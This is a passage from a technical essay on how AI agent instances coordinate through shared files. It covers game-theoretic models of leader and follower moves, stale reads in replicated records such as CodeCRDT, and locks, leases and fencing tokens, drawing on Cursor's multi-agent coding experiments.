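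If the developer can bind the follower as well, an even better policy is to cooperate on an empty read and otherwise copy the move recorded in the file. Both instances then get 3 in every run, whether or not there is a race. This agrees with a theorem by Kundu and colleagues about symmetric games, those that look the same from each player's position. If each player assumes that any change in its own strategy comes with the same change in the other's, exact copies will play whichever shared strategy gives the highest payoff. The game with the file is symmetric before either instance looks, because each is equally likely to lead, but not once one has read the other's move.

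Uncertainty about position can support cooperation without anyone committing to a policy. Gallice and Monzón (2018), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, study players who choose one after another, see what a few players just before them did, and don't know their own place in the sequence. In one of their examples, each of ten players can put 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by 2.5 and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up 1.5 ahead. Suppose each player sees only the one before it and contributes unless that player defected, so that one defection stops all later contributions. A player who defects then gets 0.25 for each contribution already made. The last player would get 2.25 by defecting, and would do so if it knew it was last. But a player who has seen one contribution could be anywhere from second to tenth, so it expects only 1.25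 from defecting and contributes to get 1.5 instead.

Nishihara (1997), in *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma*, had already shown that players who don't know the full order of moves can cooperate. The argument doesn't apply to two instances, because an instance that finds an entry in the file knows it is last. It can't influence anyone, so it has no selfish reason to cooperate. With more instances, a developer could hide the length of the record and show only the latest entries. Gallice and Monzón give a condition under which this can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player sees at least two predecessors. The payoffs used here narrowly fail that condition, however many players there are. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, seven players who each saw the two before them would meet it.

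### When it is enough to expect an observer

In some games the mere possibility that the other instance will read a move determines what both instances do, even in a run where neither reads anything. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, developed a theory of this for two players who are unsure whether their moves are visible. They had in mind cases such as firms that worry about leaks to a competitor. Their model has three possible states:

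- neither player sees the other's move
- player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move
- player 2 moves first and player 1 sees the move

A player who has seen the other's move knows the state, but one who hasn't may be moving first or may be in a game where neither player sees the other's move.

This closely describes the shared file. An instance that finds an entry knows it is moving second, but one that finds nothing can't tell whether it is moving first or at the same time as another instance. The same three states appear in a 1994 paper by Arthur Robson. *Informationally Robust Equilibria* explains that Robson used the hypothetical chance that one player's action is revealed to the other to decide which equilibria of a game to keep. Penta and Zuazo-Garin also let each player be unsure what the other believes about whether actions are visible, what the other thinks they believe, and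 so on.

The main example extends the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be. In this version, A and B each pick one of three plans, and both get nothing unless they pick the same one.

| | B picks A's favorite | B picks B's favorite | B picks the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks A's favorite | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A picks B's favorite | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
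| A picks the fallback | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both instances know that neither can see the other's move, and both know that they both know it, any choice can be rational, because each instance does best by choosing the plan it expects the other to choose. If both know that B will see A's move, A picks the plan it prefers and B goes along, because B gets 2 by matching A and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose that B can't in fact see A's move, and that both of them know this. But B thinks that A believes B can see it, and that A takes this to be common ground between them. The argument then runs as follows:

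1. B expects A to pick A's favorite, as a leader would.
2. B's best reply is to pick A's favorite too.
3. If A knows that B is thinking this way, A's best choice is also A's favorite.
4. If B knows that A knows it, B has still more reason to pick A's favorite, and so on.

A gets its favorite plan, although nobody saw its move and both knew that nobody would. Each can also know that the other knows this, and so on for any finite number of steps, as long as a belief that B can see A's move appears somewhere further along the chain. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that, if only A's move might be visible, the same result holds for all but exceptional patterns of belief. The result applies to any game in which the outcome A would bring about as leader is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that no ties in the payoffs leave the follower's reply or the leader's choice undecided.

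They also work through a case with ordinary probabilities, which fits the empty file even better. A player that hasn't seen a move assigns probability *p* to neither player seeing anything, and 1 − *p* to being the leader. A's favorite is worth at least 4(1 − *p*) to A, because a follower would match it, while B's favorite is worth at most 2 to A. If *p* is below 1/2, A should therefore pick its own favorite, whatever it thinks a blind B would do. From 1/2 up to 3/4 either favorite can be rational, and from 3/4 upward the fallback can be too. By the formula for an empty read, *p* is 1/2 when a third of all runs are races, and 3/4 when 60% are.

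But B can make the same calculation, so when races make up less than a third of runs, each instance that finds the file empty picks its own favorite. In an orderly run, the follower reads the leader's choice and matches it. In a race, A and B pick different plans and both get 0. With races in 10% of runs, the instances average 2.7 each, compared with 3 if they always agreed.

A developer could avoid this loss by telling both instances that A moves first. The instances might still race, but B would know that A has no reason to defer to it. If races make up less than half of the runs, A still does best by picking its own favorite, and B can work this out without reading A's move, so the two agree even in a race. An agreed order of moves can therefore partly substitute for seeing the first move, which may help explain why human players in some experiments favor whoever moves first, even when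 nobody can see the move.

In the stag hunt (4 each for a shared stag, 3 for hare, 0 for a lone stag hunter), no such agreement is necessary. An instance that finds the file empty gets at least 4(1 − *p*) by hunting the stag, because a follower would join it. This is more than 3 when *p* is below 1/4, that is, when races make up less than a seventh of runs. If 10% of runs are races, the stag is worth at least 3.27, even to an instance that expects a blind partner to hunt hare. Both instances therefore hunt the stag, and a race doesn't reduce their payoffs. When races are more common, Penta and Zuazo-Garin's general result still supports hunting the stag for almost all patterns of belief. But the argument no longer rests on one simple comparison, and it may require long chains of reasoning about what the other instance believes.

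### Why this does not solve the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma satisfies the technical conditions of the theory, but the theory gives no support for cooperation in it. Penta and Zuazo-Garin assume that a player who sees the other's move always makes the most profitable reply, which in this game is to defect. Both players therefore defect in every state, and uncertainty about visibility can't affect which equilibrium they play because there is only one. The assumption also rules out the copying follower, which made cooperation worthwhile for a causal reasoner.

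*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) discusses the same limit for a related idea, that players who know the order of moves act as if they could see earlier ones. In its original form, this idea only selects among a game's existing equilibria, so it predicts no effect where there is just one. The paper proposes a broader version, in which the first player mistakenly believes that the second will see its move and reply to it. This can lead to cooperation in a weaker dilemma where the second player has an incentive to copy the first. With the payoffs used here, a selfish second player that saw cooperation would still defect to get 5 instead of 3, so even the broader version predicts defection.

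Penta and Zuazo-Garin's model also doesn't cover twins. Its players compare their moves causally, which leaves out the evidential reasoning that made cooperation worthwhile when more than a fifth of runs were races. Matching can also hurt twins in the Battle of the Sexes. If both habitually pick their own favorite on an empty read, they are certain to disagree in a race. They would do better to share a rule that names a plan, such as "pick A's favorite".

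Penta and Zuazo-Garin also note that the theory covers only two players, and that its predictions may weaken if the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. They present it as a model whose predictions can fit what people do, not as an accurate account of how people reason. In the main model, a player sees the other's move perfectly or not at all, but an instance can also read an old version of a shared record and take it for the current one.

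## Stale reads in replicated records: the CodeCRDT claim protocol

When a system keeps several copies of a record, called replicas, a reader can get an old version. The replicas are on different machines so that reading is fast and the failure of one machine does not lose the data. Each instance reads and writes the replica nearest to it, and the system then passes every change on to the other replicas.

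Suppose A and B use different replicas, and a change takes 120 milliseconds to get from one to the other. A makes its move and writes its entry at noon. B opens the file 60 milliseconds later, finds it empty, and makes a blind move, although A had finished writing before B started to read. With a single file, A would have been the leader and B the follower.

In the timing model, the delay lengthens the read-to-write window. If two instances each think for 30 seconds and share a record with a 200-millisecond delay, they race when they open the file less than 30.2 seconds apart. Over a ten-minute period, the delay raises the chance of a race only from 9.75% to 9.81%. It matters more for instances that have settled on a policy in advance and can read, move and write in a single tool call. Their window grows from 0.07 to 0.27 seconds, which raises their chance of a race from about 0.02% to 0.09%.

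### Eventual consistency and linearizability

Eventual consistency requires only that replicas end up the same after changes stop, with no time limit. Until they agree, a reader may get the new value or an old one, and usually cannot tell which.

Linearizability, as Herlihy and Wing defined it in *Linearizability* (1990), is much stricter. Every operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between a program's request and the answer it receives. If A's write finishes before B's read starts, B must see A's entry. If the two overlap, B may get the old or the new version.

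Even then, there are limits on what a read can return. In one of Herlihy and Wing's examples, several programs share a number. One program is still writing a 1 when another reads the number and gets 1, so the write must already have taken effect. A third program then writes 0. Any read after that must return 0, even though the write of the 1 was still running when the third program began.

A linearizable record ensures that a follower sees the current state when it reads. As with atomic reads and writes, though, another instance can still act while the follower decides what to do.

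### How agents claim tasks in CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system in which agents coordinate through a replicated document instead of sending each other messages. All of them run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent writes the outline of a small web application and leaves a TODO marker wherever code is missing. Up to five other agents then start at the same time, and each picks a TODO and writes the code for it.

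The document is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. Each agent can change its replica at any time without coordinating with the others, and a fixed rule merges the changes so that all replicas end up identical. When two agents insert text in the same place, the rule keeps both insertions and orders them the same way in every replica. Some fields hold only one value, such as the name of the agent assigned to a TODO. If two agents write to such a field at the same time, the rule keeps the write with the higher counter and breaks ties using the agents' ID numbers.

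An agent claims a TODO in four steps:

1. It scans its replica for a TODO that nobody has claimed.
2. It writes its own name in the field for the assigned agent.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds and reads the field again.
4. If the field still contains its name, it starts work. Otherwise it tries again.

An agent's move is to start work on a particular TODO, and its claim only announces that move. The agents do best when they work on different TODOs, so each has a reason to find out what the others have chosen before it starts.

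Pugachev ran 600 trials on six programming tasks. For each task, agents worked in parallel in 50 trials and one after another in the other 50. Working in parallel took 13% longer overall, but it was 21% faster on a tic-tac-toe game and 39% slower on a program that animates algorithms, the two extremes. On the three tasks where parallel work was slower, the agents also wrote about two to three times as much code when working in parallel, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra time went into coordination.

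The replicas always ended up identical, but in a sample of 60 runs, Pugachev found contradictions in the code, such as duplicate declarations. The paper puts their rate at 5–10%, but also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, and these figures can't all measure the same thing. Pugachev did not report how often two agents claimed the same TODO, and relied instead on a proof that this cannot happen.

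### A gap in the safety proof

According to Pugachev's theorem, once the replicas have converged, at most one agent has successfully claimed any given TODO. The proof starts from the merging rule, which picks the same winner among competing claims in every replica. Each agent waits before rereading the field, so it sees the field after the replicas have converged, and only the winner can find its own name there.

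The weak point is the wait. The proof assumes that every competing claim arrives within 50 milliseconds, but Pugachev reports that changes took a median of 50 milliseconds to spread and that the 95th percentile was 200 milliseconds. By these figures, about half of all changes take longer than the wait. Elsewhere the paper gives a synchronization time of under 10 milliseconds, and a convergence time of under 200 milliseconds in a test with five agents. It doesn't explain how the figures fit together. If no change ever took longer than 10 milliseconds to reach every replica, the protocol would be safe. With a delay of 120 milliseconds, it can fail as follows:

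| Time | A and its replica | B and its replica |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A finds the TODO free and writes "A" | |
| 20 ms | | B finds the TODO free and writes "B" |
| 50 ms | A reads "A" and starts work | |
| 70 ms | | B reads "B" and starts work |
| 120 ms | | A's claim arrives |
| 140 ms | B's claim arrives | |

Neither agent learns anything from its second read, because each finds only what it wrote in its own replica. By 140 milliseconds, the merging rule has selected one name, say B's, and the replicas have converged on it, as the CRDT guarantees. But A is already writing code for a TODO that now carries B's name. If both agents insert their code, the document will keep both versions. This could produce duplicate declarations like those in Pugachev's sample, although such duplicates can have other causes.

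A wait somewhat longer than the delay is still too short. Suppose changes take 40 milliseconds to arrive and each agent waits 50 milliseconds before checking its claim. A writes its claim at 0 milliseconds, and B, whose replica still shows the TODO as free, writes its own at 30. A finds its own name at 50 milliseconds and starts work. B's claim reaches A at 70. If the merging rule favors B, B also finds its own name at 80 milliseconds and starts the same work. B can write at any time until A's claim arrives, and B's claim can take just as long to reach A. The wait therefore has to be at least twice the longest possible delay.

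No fixed wait is safe unless the delay has an upper limit, and eventual consistency doesn't provide one. If the longest delay were 200 milliseconds, a wait of 400 would be enough and would add little to runs that take about a minute. But one change in twenty takes longer than 200 milliseconds, and a lost connection can hold up a change for much longer. CodeCRDT's software pauses for 1 to 30 seconds before each attempt to reconnect. CRDTs are designed to let people keep working offline, and an agent that claims a TODO while offline will always find its own name in the field.

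Collisions are most likely at the start, when all the agents begin looking for TODOs at once. If two agents claim the same TODO simultaneously, the loser wrongly starts work whenever the winner's claim takes more than 50 milliseconds to arrive. Based on the reported median delay, this would happen in about half of such cases.

All changes in CodeCRDT already pass through a single relay server, so a developer could have agents wait for that server to confirm a claim. Pugachev also mentions replicated logs with linearizable reads as an alternative that needs more coordination, but did not test one.

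### Writing before reading

CodeCRDT's agents write a claim and then check it, whereas the instances that raced on an empty file read it before they wrote. Suppose that A and B each make their move, write it on a separate line of the file, and only then read the file. If these reads and writes fall into one order that both instances see, at least one instance finds the other's entry:

| Order of events | A finds | B finds |
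|---|---|---|
| A writes, A reads, B writes, B reads | nothing | A's entry |
| B writes, B reads, A writes, A reads | B's entry | nothing |
| Both write before either reads (four possible orders) | B's entry | A's entry |

Whichever instance writes last reads the file after both entries are in it. No order now leaves both instances with an empty file, as four of the six did when the instances read first. But each instance has already moved by the time it reads, so the game is simultaneous in all six orders.

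Reading is more useful if the entry only announces a move that the instance will make later, as in CodeCRDT. Suppose A writes its announcement, then reads the file and finds nothing from B. A then knows that B has not written yet and will read A's announcement before it moves. A couldn't know this if it had read the empty file before writing. A's announcement still has to be binding. If A finds an entry from B, it can't tell whether B has also seen A's, so plain reads and writes cannot always settle which instance is first.

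A and B could also write to two separate records. Herlihy and Wing proved that a system is linearizable if each object in it is, so a designer only has to make each record linearizable.

When writes are delayed, both instances can write and then read without seeing the other's write. *x86-TSO* (2010), a paper by Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues on Intel and AMD processors, describes the same problem in the store-buffering test. Two memory cells, *x* and *y*, both start at 0. One processor writes 1 to *x* and then reads *y*, while another writes 1 to *y* and then reads *x*. Both can read 0, although none of the six ways to interleave these operations would produce that result. This happens because each processor holds its recent writes in a private queue before they reach shared memory, and it can read the other cell in the meantime.

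In Sewell and colleagues' model, a processor that reads a cell it has just written gets the value from its own queue. A CodeCRDT agent is in a similar position when it checks its claim and finds its own name. An instruction called a memory fence makes a processor empty its queue before it reads anything else. CodeCRDT's wait is meant to serve the same purpose, but it ends after 50 milliseconds whether or not the claim has arrived.

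If more than two instances share a record, they may also disagree about who came first. In another test, two processors each write to a different cell, and two others read both cells in opposite orders. One reader might see only the change to *x*, and the other only the change to *y*. Intel and AMD now rule this out, and Sewell and colleagues did not observe it on real processors. But if a document's replicas update slowly, an instance whose replica is close to A's could take A for the leader while one close to B takes B.

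### What if the follower reads the wrong move?

In the cases so far, the follower didn't see the leader's entry. The follower might instead read an entry that doesn't match the leader's move. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even a very small rate of such errors can, in theory, eliminate the leader's whole advantage from moving first.

Bagwell's example has two moves, S and C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who studied companies that choose how much to produce, either one after the other (Stackelberg) or at the same time (Cournot). Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives these payoffs, with the leader's first:

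| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does (6 instead of 5 if the follower plays S, 4 instead of 3 if it plays C). The follower expects this and plays C too, so both get 4. If the follower can see the move, its best reply is to match it. The leader then gets 5 for S and 4 for C, so it plays S and gets 1 more than it does when its move is hidden.

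Suppose the follower reads the wrong move 1% of the time, and both players know this. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it will treat any entry that reads "C" as an error and play S whatever it reads. But then the leader does better by playing C, which gives it 6 instead of 5. The leader therefore can't be certain to play S in equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

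If neither player chooses at random, the only equilibrium is the one from the simultaneous game. The leader plays C, the follower plays C whatever it reads, and both get 4. This holds even with an error rate of one in a million, as long as the follower could read either entry after either move.

### The replies to Bagwell

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If players can randomize, the game also has an equilibrium close to the one where the follower sees the move perfectly. With 1% errors, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. The leader then plays C as often as an entry is wrong, so an entry that reads "C" is equally likely to be true or false. When the follower sees such an entry, it has no reason to prefer either reply, and it plays S about 49% of the time.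 That makes S and C equally good for the leader, which earns 4.99 on average, almost the full 5.

Turocy computed all the equilibria at this error rate and found three: the one in which both always play C, the one near S, and one in which the leader rarely plays S. The equilibrium near S exists as long as the follower reads the right move at least three quarters of the time.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing between equilibria that picks the one near S. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, instead studied players who gradually learn or evolve, and almost all the processes they tried led to C. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with more players, except with special payoffs, small errors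 always leave an equilibrium close to at least one outcome of the error-free sequential game.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace the problem to the follower's certainty. A follower that already knows what the leader will do learns nothing from reading, so the leader can't influence it through the record. Morgan and Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that the problem also arises when reading takes a little effort. A follower that is sure of the leader's move won't make the effort to see it, so the leader plays as if nobody were watching. For an instance, the effort might be an extra tool call to open the file. Morgan and Várdy also found that the leader's advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

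Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that followers are rarely so certain of the leader's move in practice. In Bagwell's example, the follower should believe an entry that reads "C" if the leader plays C more often than entries are wrong. If entries are wrong only once in a million, a language model's ordinary randomness may well make it play C often enough. Bagwell's argument is more likely to apply to twins, because a follower that runs on the leader's model might trust its own prediction more than the record.

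Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the argument on 142 people, most of them economics students, with payoffs much like Bagwell's. Each leader put a written choice in an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower read the outside, chose a reply, and then opened the envelope. In the version without errors, the experimenters showed the follower the leader's choice. The players changed partners after every round.

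| Chance of wrong information | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, with ten rounds instead of five | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers mostly trusted the information they received, even when it could be wrong. Over all rounds, they read "S" 212 times and replied with C only 16 times. Leaders learned to rely on this, and by the last round most of them were playing S. The first round with 10% errors was closer to Bagwell's prediction, so experience seems to matter. Huck and Müller suspected that leaders in the error-free version moved away from S in later rounds out of boredom.

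### Missing entries do less harm than wrong ones

Bagwell's argument works only if the follower can dismiss an entry as an error. If instances write each entry once and never change it, a follower reading a slow replica can't do this, because it finds either the true entry or nothing. If it reads "C", the leader must have played C, whatever the follower expected.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze this case too. In their model, the follower either sees the leader's move correctly or knows that it has seen nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. The same analysis works with Bagwell's payoffs. Let *v* be the probability that the entry arrives in time, and suppose that a follower that sees nothing expects S and plays S. The leader then gets 5 for playing S. If it plays C, it gets 4 when the follower sees the move and 6 when it doesn't, for an average of

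4*v* + 6(1 − *v*), or 6 − 2*v*.

Playing S is at least as good whenever *v* is 1/2 or more. The threshold is 3/4 in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, which has different payoffs. With Bagwell's payoffs, a leader can therefore keep its whole advantage when a tenth of its entries fail to arrive in time. It loses that advantage when one entry in a million is wrong, unless the players randomize.

Slow replicas can also show wrong entries if instances can overwrite the record. If A writes "C" and later changes it to "S", a lagging replica still shows "C". Similarly, at 50 milliseconds in the CodeCRDT timeline, A's replica lists A as assigned to the TODO, although B has already written the claim that will replace A's.

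Bagwell's argument also doesn't apply to a follower committed to copying whatever it reads, since such a follower never considers whether an entry is plausible. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shared file, errors then only change the average payoffs. If a fraction *e* of entries are wrong, the leader averages 3 − 3*e* for cooperating and 1 + 4*e* for defecting, so it should cooperate as long as *e* is below 2/7, or about 29%. If the same fraction of entries are missing instead, and the follower cooperates when it finds nothing, the leader always gets 3 for cooperating and still averages 1 + 4*e* for defecting, so it should cooperate as long as fewer than half of the entries are missing.

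## Locks: Cursor's shared coordination file

A lock can stop two instances from both reading a record while it is empty, which can happen even if the record never returns an old version. The lock is a token that only one instance can hold at a time, and an instance must hold it to use the record. If B asks for the lock while A has it, B waits until A releases it. Programmers call this mutual exclusion, and Edsger Dijkstra published the first solution in 1965.

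### What the lock has to cover

Suppose A and B each think for 30 seconds, and B opens the file ten seconds after A. A programmer who worries only about damage to the file might have them take the lock just to write:

| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | reads the empty file, starts thinking | |
| 12:00:10 | | reads the empty file, starts thinking |
| 12:00:30 | moves, takes the lock, adds its entry, releases the lock | |
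| 12:00:40 | | moves, takes the lock, adds its entry, releases the lock |

The lock protects the file because B can't write while A is writing. Both entries survive as long as B appends its line instead of saving its old copy of the file. But both instances chose their moves after reading an empty file, so neither knew the other's move.

For A's move to be an observed move, each instance has to take the lock before it reads, and keep it while it thinks, moves and writes:

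| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | takes the lock, reads the empty file, starts thinking | |
| 12:00:10 | | asks for the lock and has to wait |
| 12:00:30 | moves, adds its entry, releases the lock | takes the lock, reads A's entry, starts thinking |
| 12:01:00 | | moves, adds its entry, releases the lock |

A is now the leader and B the follower, and B finishes 20 seconds later than before. A has to make its move before it releases the lock. If A wrote "I cooperate", released the lock and then moved, B would read only an announcement of A's move.

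Yang and colleagues explain that many systems have two kinds of lock. Several agents can hold a shared lock for reading at the same time, but only one can hold an exclusive lock for writing. In the game, a shared lock would let both instances read the empty file together, so each instance needs the exclusive lock before reading.

Taking the lock must itself be atomic. If the lock is a line such as "in use by A", two instances can race to add it. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system with a similar weakness, in which coding agents claim work by writing to lasting records. This makes duplicate work rarer, but a race is still possible between reading a record and writing to it.

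With a working lock, an instance that finds the file empty must be the leader, so it can safely cooperate if the follower will copy its move. But evidential twins that would defect as followers can be worse off with a lock. Without one, the slow pair that thinks for 131 seconds cooperates on an empty read and averages about 2.70 each. With a lock, an empty read rules out a race, so the leader defects and each gets 1.

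If two instances start at random times within ten minutes and each holds the lock for 30 seconds while it thinks, one of them has to wait in 9.75% of games, and that wait averages about 15 seconds. But if twenty instances start together and each holds the lock for 30 seconds, the last one waits nine and a half minutes.

### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried locks with about that many agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's attempts to have large groups of agents work on one project, such as a web browser built from scratch. In the first design, all agents were equals. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task, and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

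Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a second post by Lin, puts the figure at one to three.

If an agent working alone would hold the lock for a third of its time, three such agents keep the lock in constant use, and a fourth adds no throughput. A limit of two or three agents therefore implies that each agent working alone would hold the lock for between a third and a half of its time. For twenty agents to stay busy, each could hold it for at most 5% of its time. Lin doesn't break down the waiting time, and some of it may come from locks that agents forgot to release.

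According to the second post, the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant, and more prompting didn't help. They also rarely used a tool Cursor gave them for waiting on another agent's work. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that managing locks is far harder for a model than working in a system that enforces them automatically. They add that training data contains few examples of situations such as being refused a lock.

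In the game, an agent that ignores the lock brings back the race. Even if A holds the lock from its first read to its last write, B can still open the empty file and move. Locks that bind only those who ask for them are called advisory. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains why Google chose advisory locks for Chubby, the service its programs use to coordinate. One reason was that Google's developers already wrote checks into their programs to confirm that the lock was held. Such checks are a reasonable basis for trusting ordinary programs, but a weaker one for trusting agents that may forget the lock between steps.

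*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) takes the decision away from the agents. In the strictest mode, a trusted program writes to the files on their behalf and refuses any agent that doesn't currently have the right to make the change. Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of programming tasks. Uncoordinated agents working in parallel succeeded on two pairs, while agents under the most cautious version of Claim Plane succeeded on all six. However, that version made the agents take turns on every pair, and agents that were simply run one after another succeeded on four. Nikolaev considers the sample too small to compare the methods.

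### From choosing tasks to receiving them

Cursor next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, the kind of write-time check that Khan also tested. Lin found this simpler and more robust, since agents no longer had a lock to wait for or forget. According to the second post, it reduced the overhead but didn't end the confusion.

It also didn't change what the agents chose to do. With nobody in charge, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Ordering claims better can't fix this, just as taking turns doesn't by itself produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

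Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and workers carry them out. In the final design, a planner can hand part of its area to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and writes a report for the planner that requested the task. Workers don't communicate with each other. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour.

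The lock was meant to make agents choose tasks one at a time, but workers no longer choose their own tasks. Each planner divides up the work in its own area, so no worker needs to see what another has claimed. A developer could likewise have a third instance choose both moves for A and B, but then A and B would no longer be playing a game.

Lin reports no controlled comparison of the designs, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new roles and how much from better instructions. A later episode supports the diagnosis that the lock was a bottleneck. Cursor had added an agent to check and merge everyone's work, but with hundreds of workers, this agent became a bottleneck too. Cursor removed it and accepted that agents would sometimes change the same code and have to resolve the conflicts afterwards.

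Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann's (2016) essay on distributed locks separates locks that save effort from locks that prevent wrong results. If two coding agents claim the same task, they mostly waste effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, an instance that cooperates because it wrongly believes its move will be copied can score 0, and may be unable to undo the move.

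### When the holder crashes or is slow

If A crashes while holding the lock, B could wait forever. The usual remedy is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's right to change a document lasts 30 seconds by default. If the agent hasn't saved its work by then, the system treats it as crashed, restores the last saved version, and lets other agents change the document.

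But a slow agent looks the same as a crashed one. When Parakhin tested the system on cloud machines where model responses took more than 20 seconds, leases repeatedly ran out before the model had finished, and the system threw away valid work. Parakhin offers only rules of thumb for choosing the time limit. The median response in Khan's S-Bus tests took 131 seconds, so a 30-second lease would expire during at least half of those responses. A longer lease would fix this, but other agents would then wait longer after a real crash.

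*LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, lets the holder of a lease renew it before it expires. The software that runs an instance could do this automatically while the model is generating text. But an instance may still lose its lease if its connection fails or its machine pauses.

Kleppmann describes how a lease can fail. A program takes a lease, reads a file, and then pauses, perhaps while it clears unused data from memory. The lease expires, and a second program takes it and changes the file. The first program then resumes and writes to the file as if it still held the lease. The database HBase used to have this fault. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write sent before the lease expired, and at GitHub such delays once reached about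 90 seconds.

In the game, if A's lease on the lock expires while A is thinking, B can also read the empty file. Both then move without seeing the other's move, even though each took the lock correctly.

### Numbered tokens

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time a program takes the lock. The holder sends its number with each write, and the store rejects any write whose number is lower than one it has already processed. In Kleppmann's example, the store processes a write from the second program with number 34, then rejects a late write from the first program with number 33. Chubby had a version of this in 2006, and both LAP and Claim Plane use it for agents.

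The essay criticized Redlock, a way of locking across several servers that run the Redis database. Redlock has no such numbers and relies on assumptions about timing. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended Redlock as safe in practice. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide to the method, both sides agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the store can check them.

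For the game, though, it isn't enough to check the numbers on writes. Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds and A needs 40:

| Time | A, with number 33 | B, with number 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | takes the lock, reads the empty file | |
| 12:00:30 | is still thinking when its lease expires | takes the lock, reads the empty file |
| 12:00:40 | moves and sends its entry | |
| 12:00:55 | | moves and sends its entry |

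At 12:00:40 the store hasn't yet processed a write with number 34, so it accepts A's entry. The entries are in the right order, but both moves are blind. The store can prevent this by recording B's number when B reads the file. Kleppmann recommends using tokens for every access under the lock, which would include reads. The store could also check with the lock service whether A's number is still valid, which is one of the two checks Burrows describes.

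Even this blocks only A's entry. If A made a payment through another tool, the money has gone and the file doesn't show it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise notes that a lease expiring doesn't undo an action already under way, and that a new number isn't evidence that the previous holder did nothing. The payment tool therefore has to check the number too. If it rejects A's payment, A can take the lock again, read B's entry, and move as the follower.

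B can also use the numbers to interpret an empty file. If they start from 1 in each game, an instance with number 1 knows that nobody held the lock before it. An instance with number 2 that finds no entry knows that the other took the lock but wrote nothing in the file. The other may have crashed before moving, moved without recording it, or still be thinking, so the second instance can't be sure that it is the leader.

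### Who gets to lead

A lock ensures that one instance leads, but it doesn't specify which one. The leader is usually whichever instance asked first. This is fine for Chubby, which Google built partly to pick a leader from a group of equivalent servers.

In database theory, too, either order is acceptable. The tests in *CoAgent* accepted any result that the two agents could have produced by working one after the other. In one test, an agent repaired services that were running a faulty version of some software, while another set up a trial copy of one of them. Without coordination, the copy ended up with the faulty version, though it would have had the right version if the agents had worked in turn, in either order. With locks, the result was right, but the work took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 for running the agents in turn, because the two blocked each other and one had to start again.

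In a game, the order can matter a great deal:

| Game | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, follower copies | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both selfish | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate on an empty file and otherwise defect | 0 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 |
| Battle of the Sexes with a fallback | 4 | 2 |
| Matching game: one player wins 1 if the moves match, the other if they differ | 0 | 1 |

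In the Battle of the Sexes, both instances want to lead, so each has a reason to grab the lock as early as it can. If each gets the lock half the time, they average a payoff of 3, compared with 2.7 when a tenth of runs are races. But an instance on a faster machine might get the lock nearly every time.

In the matching game, the follower always wins because it can see the leader's move before choosing its own. So each instance does better if the other takes the lock first, and both may wait indefinitely. Without a lock, they could choose at random and each win half the time.

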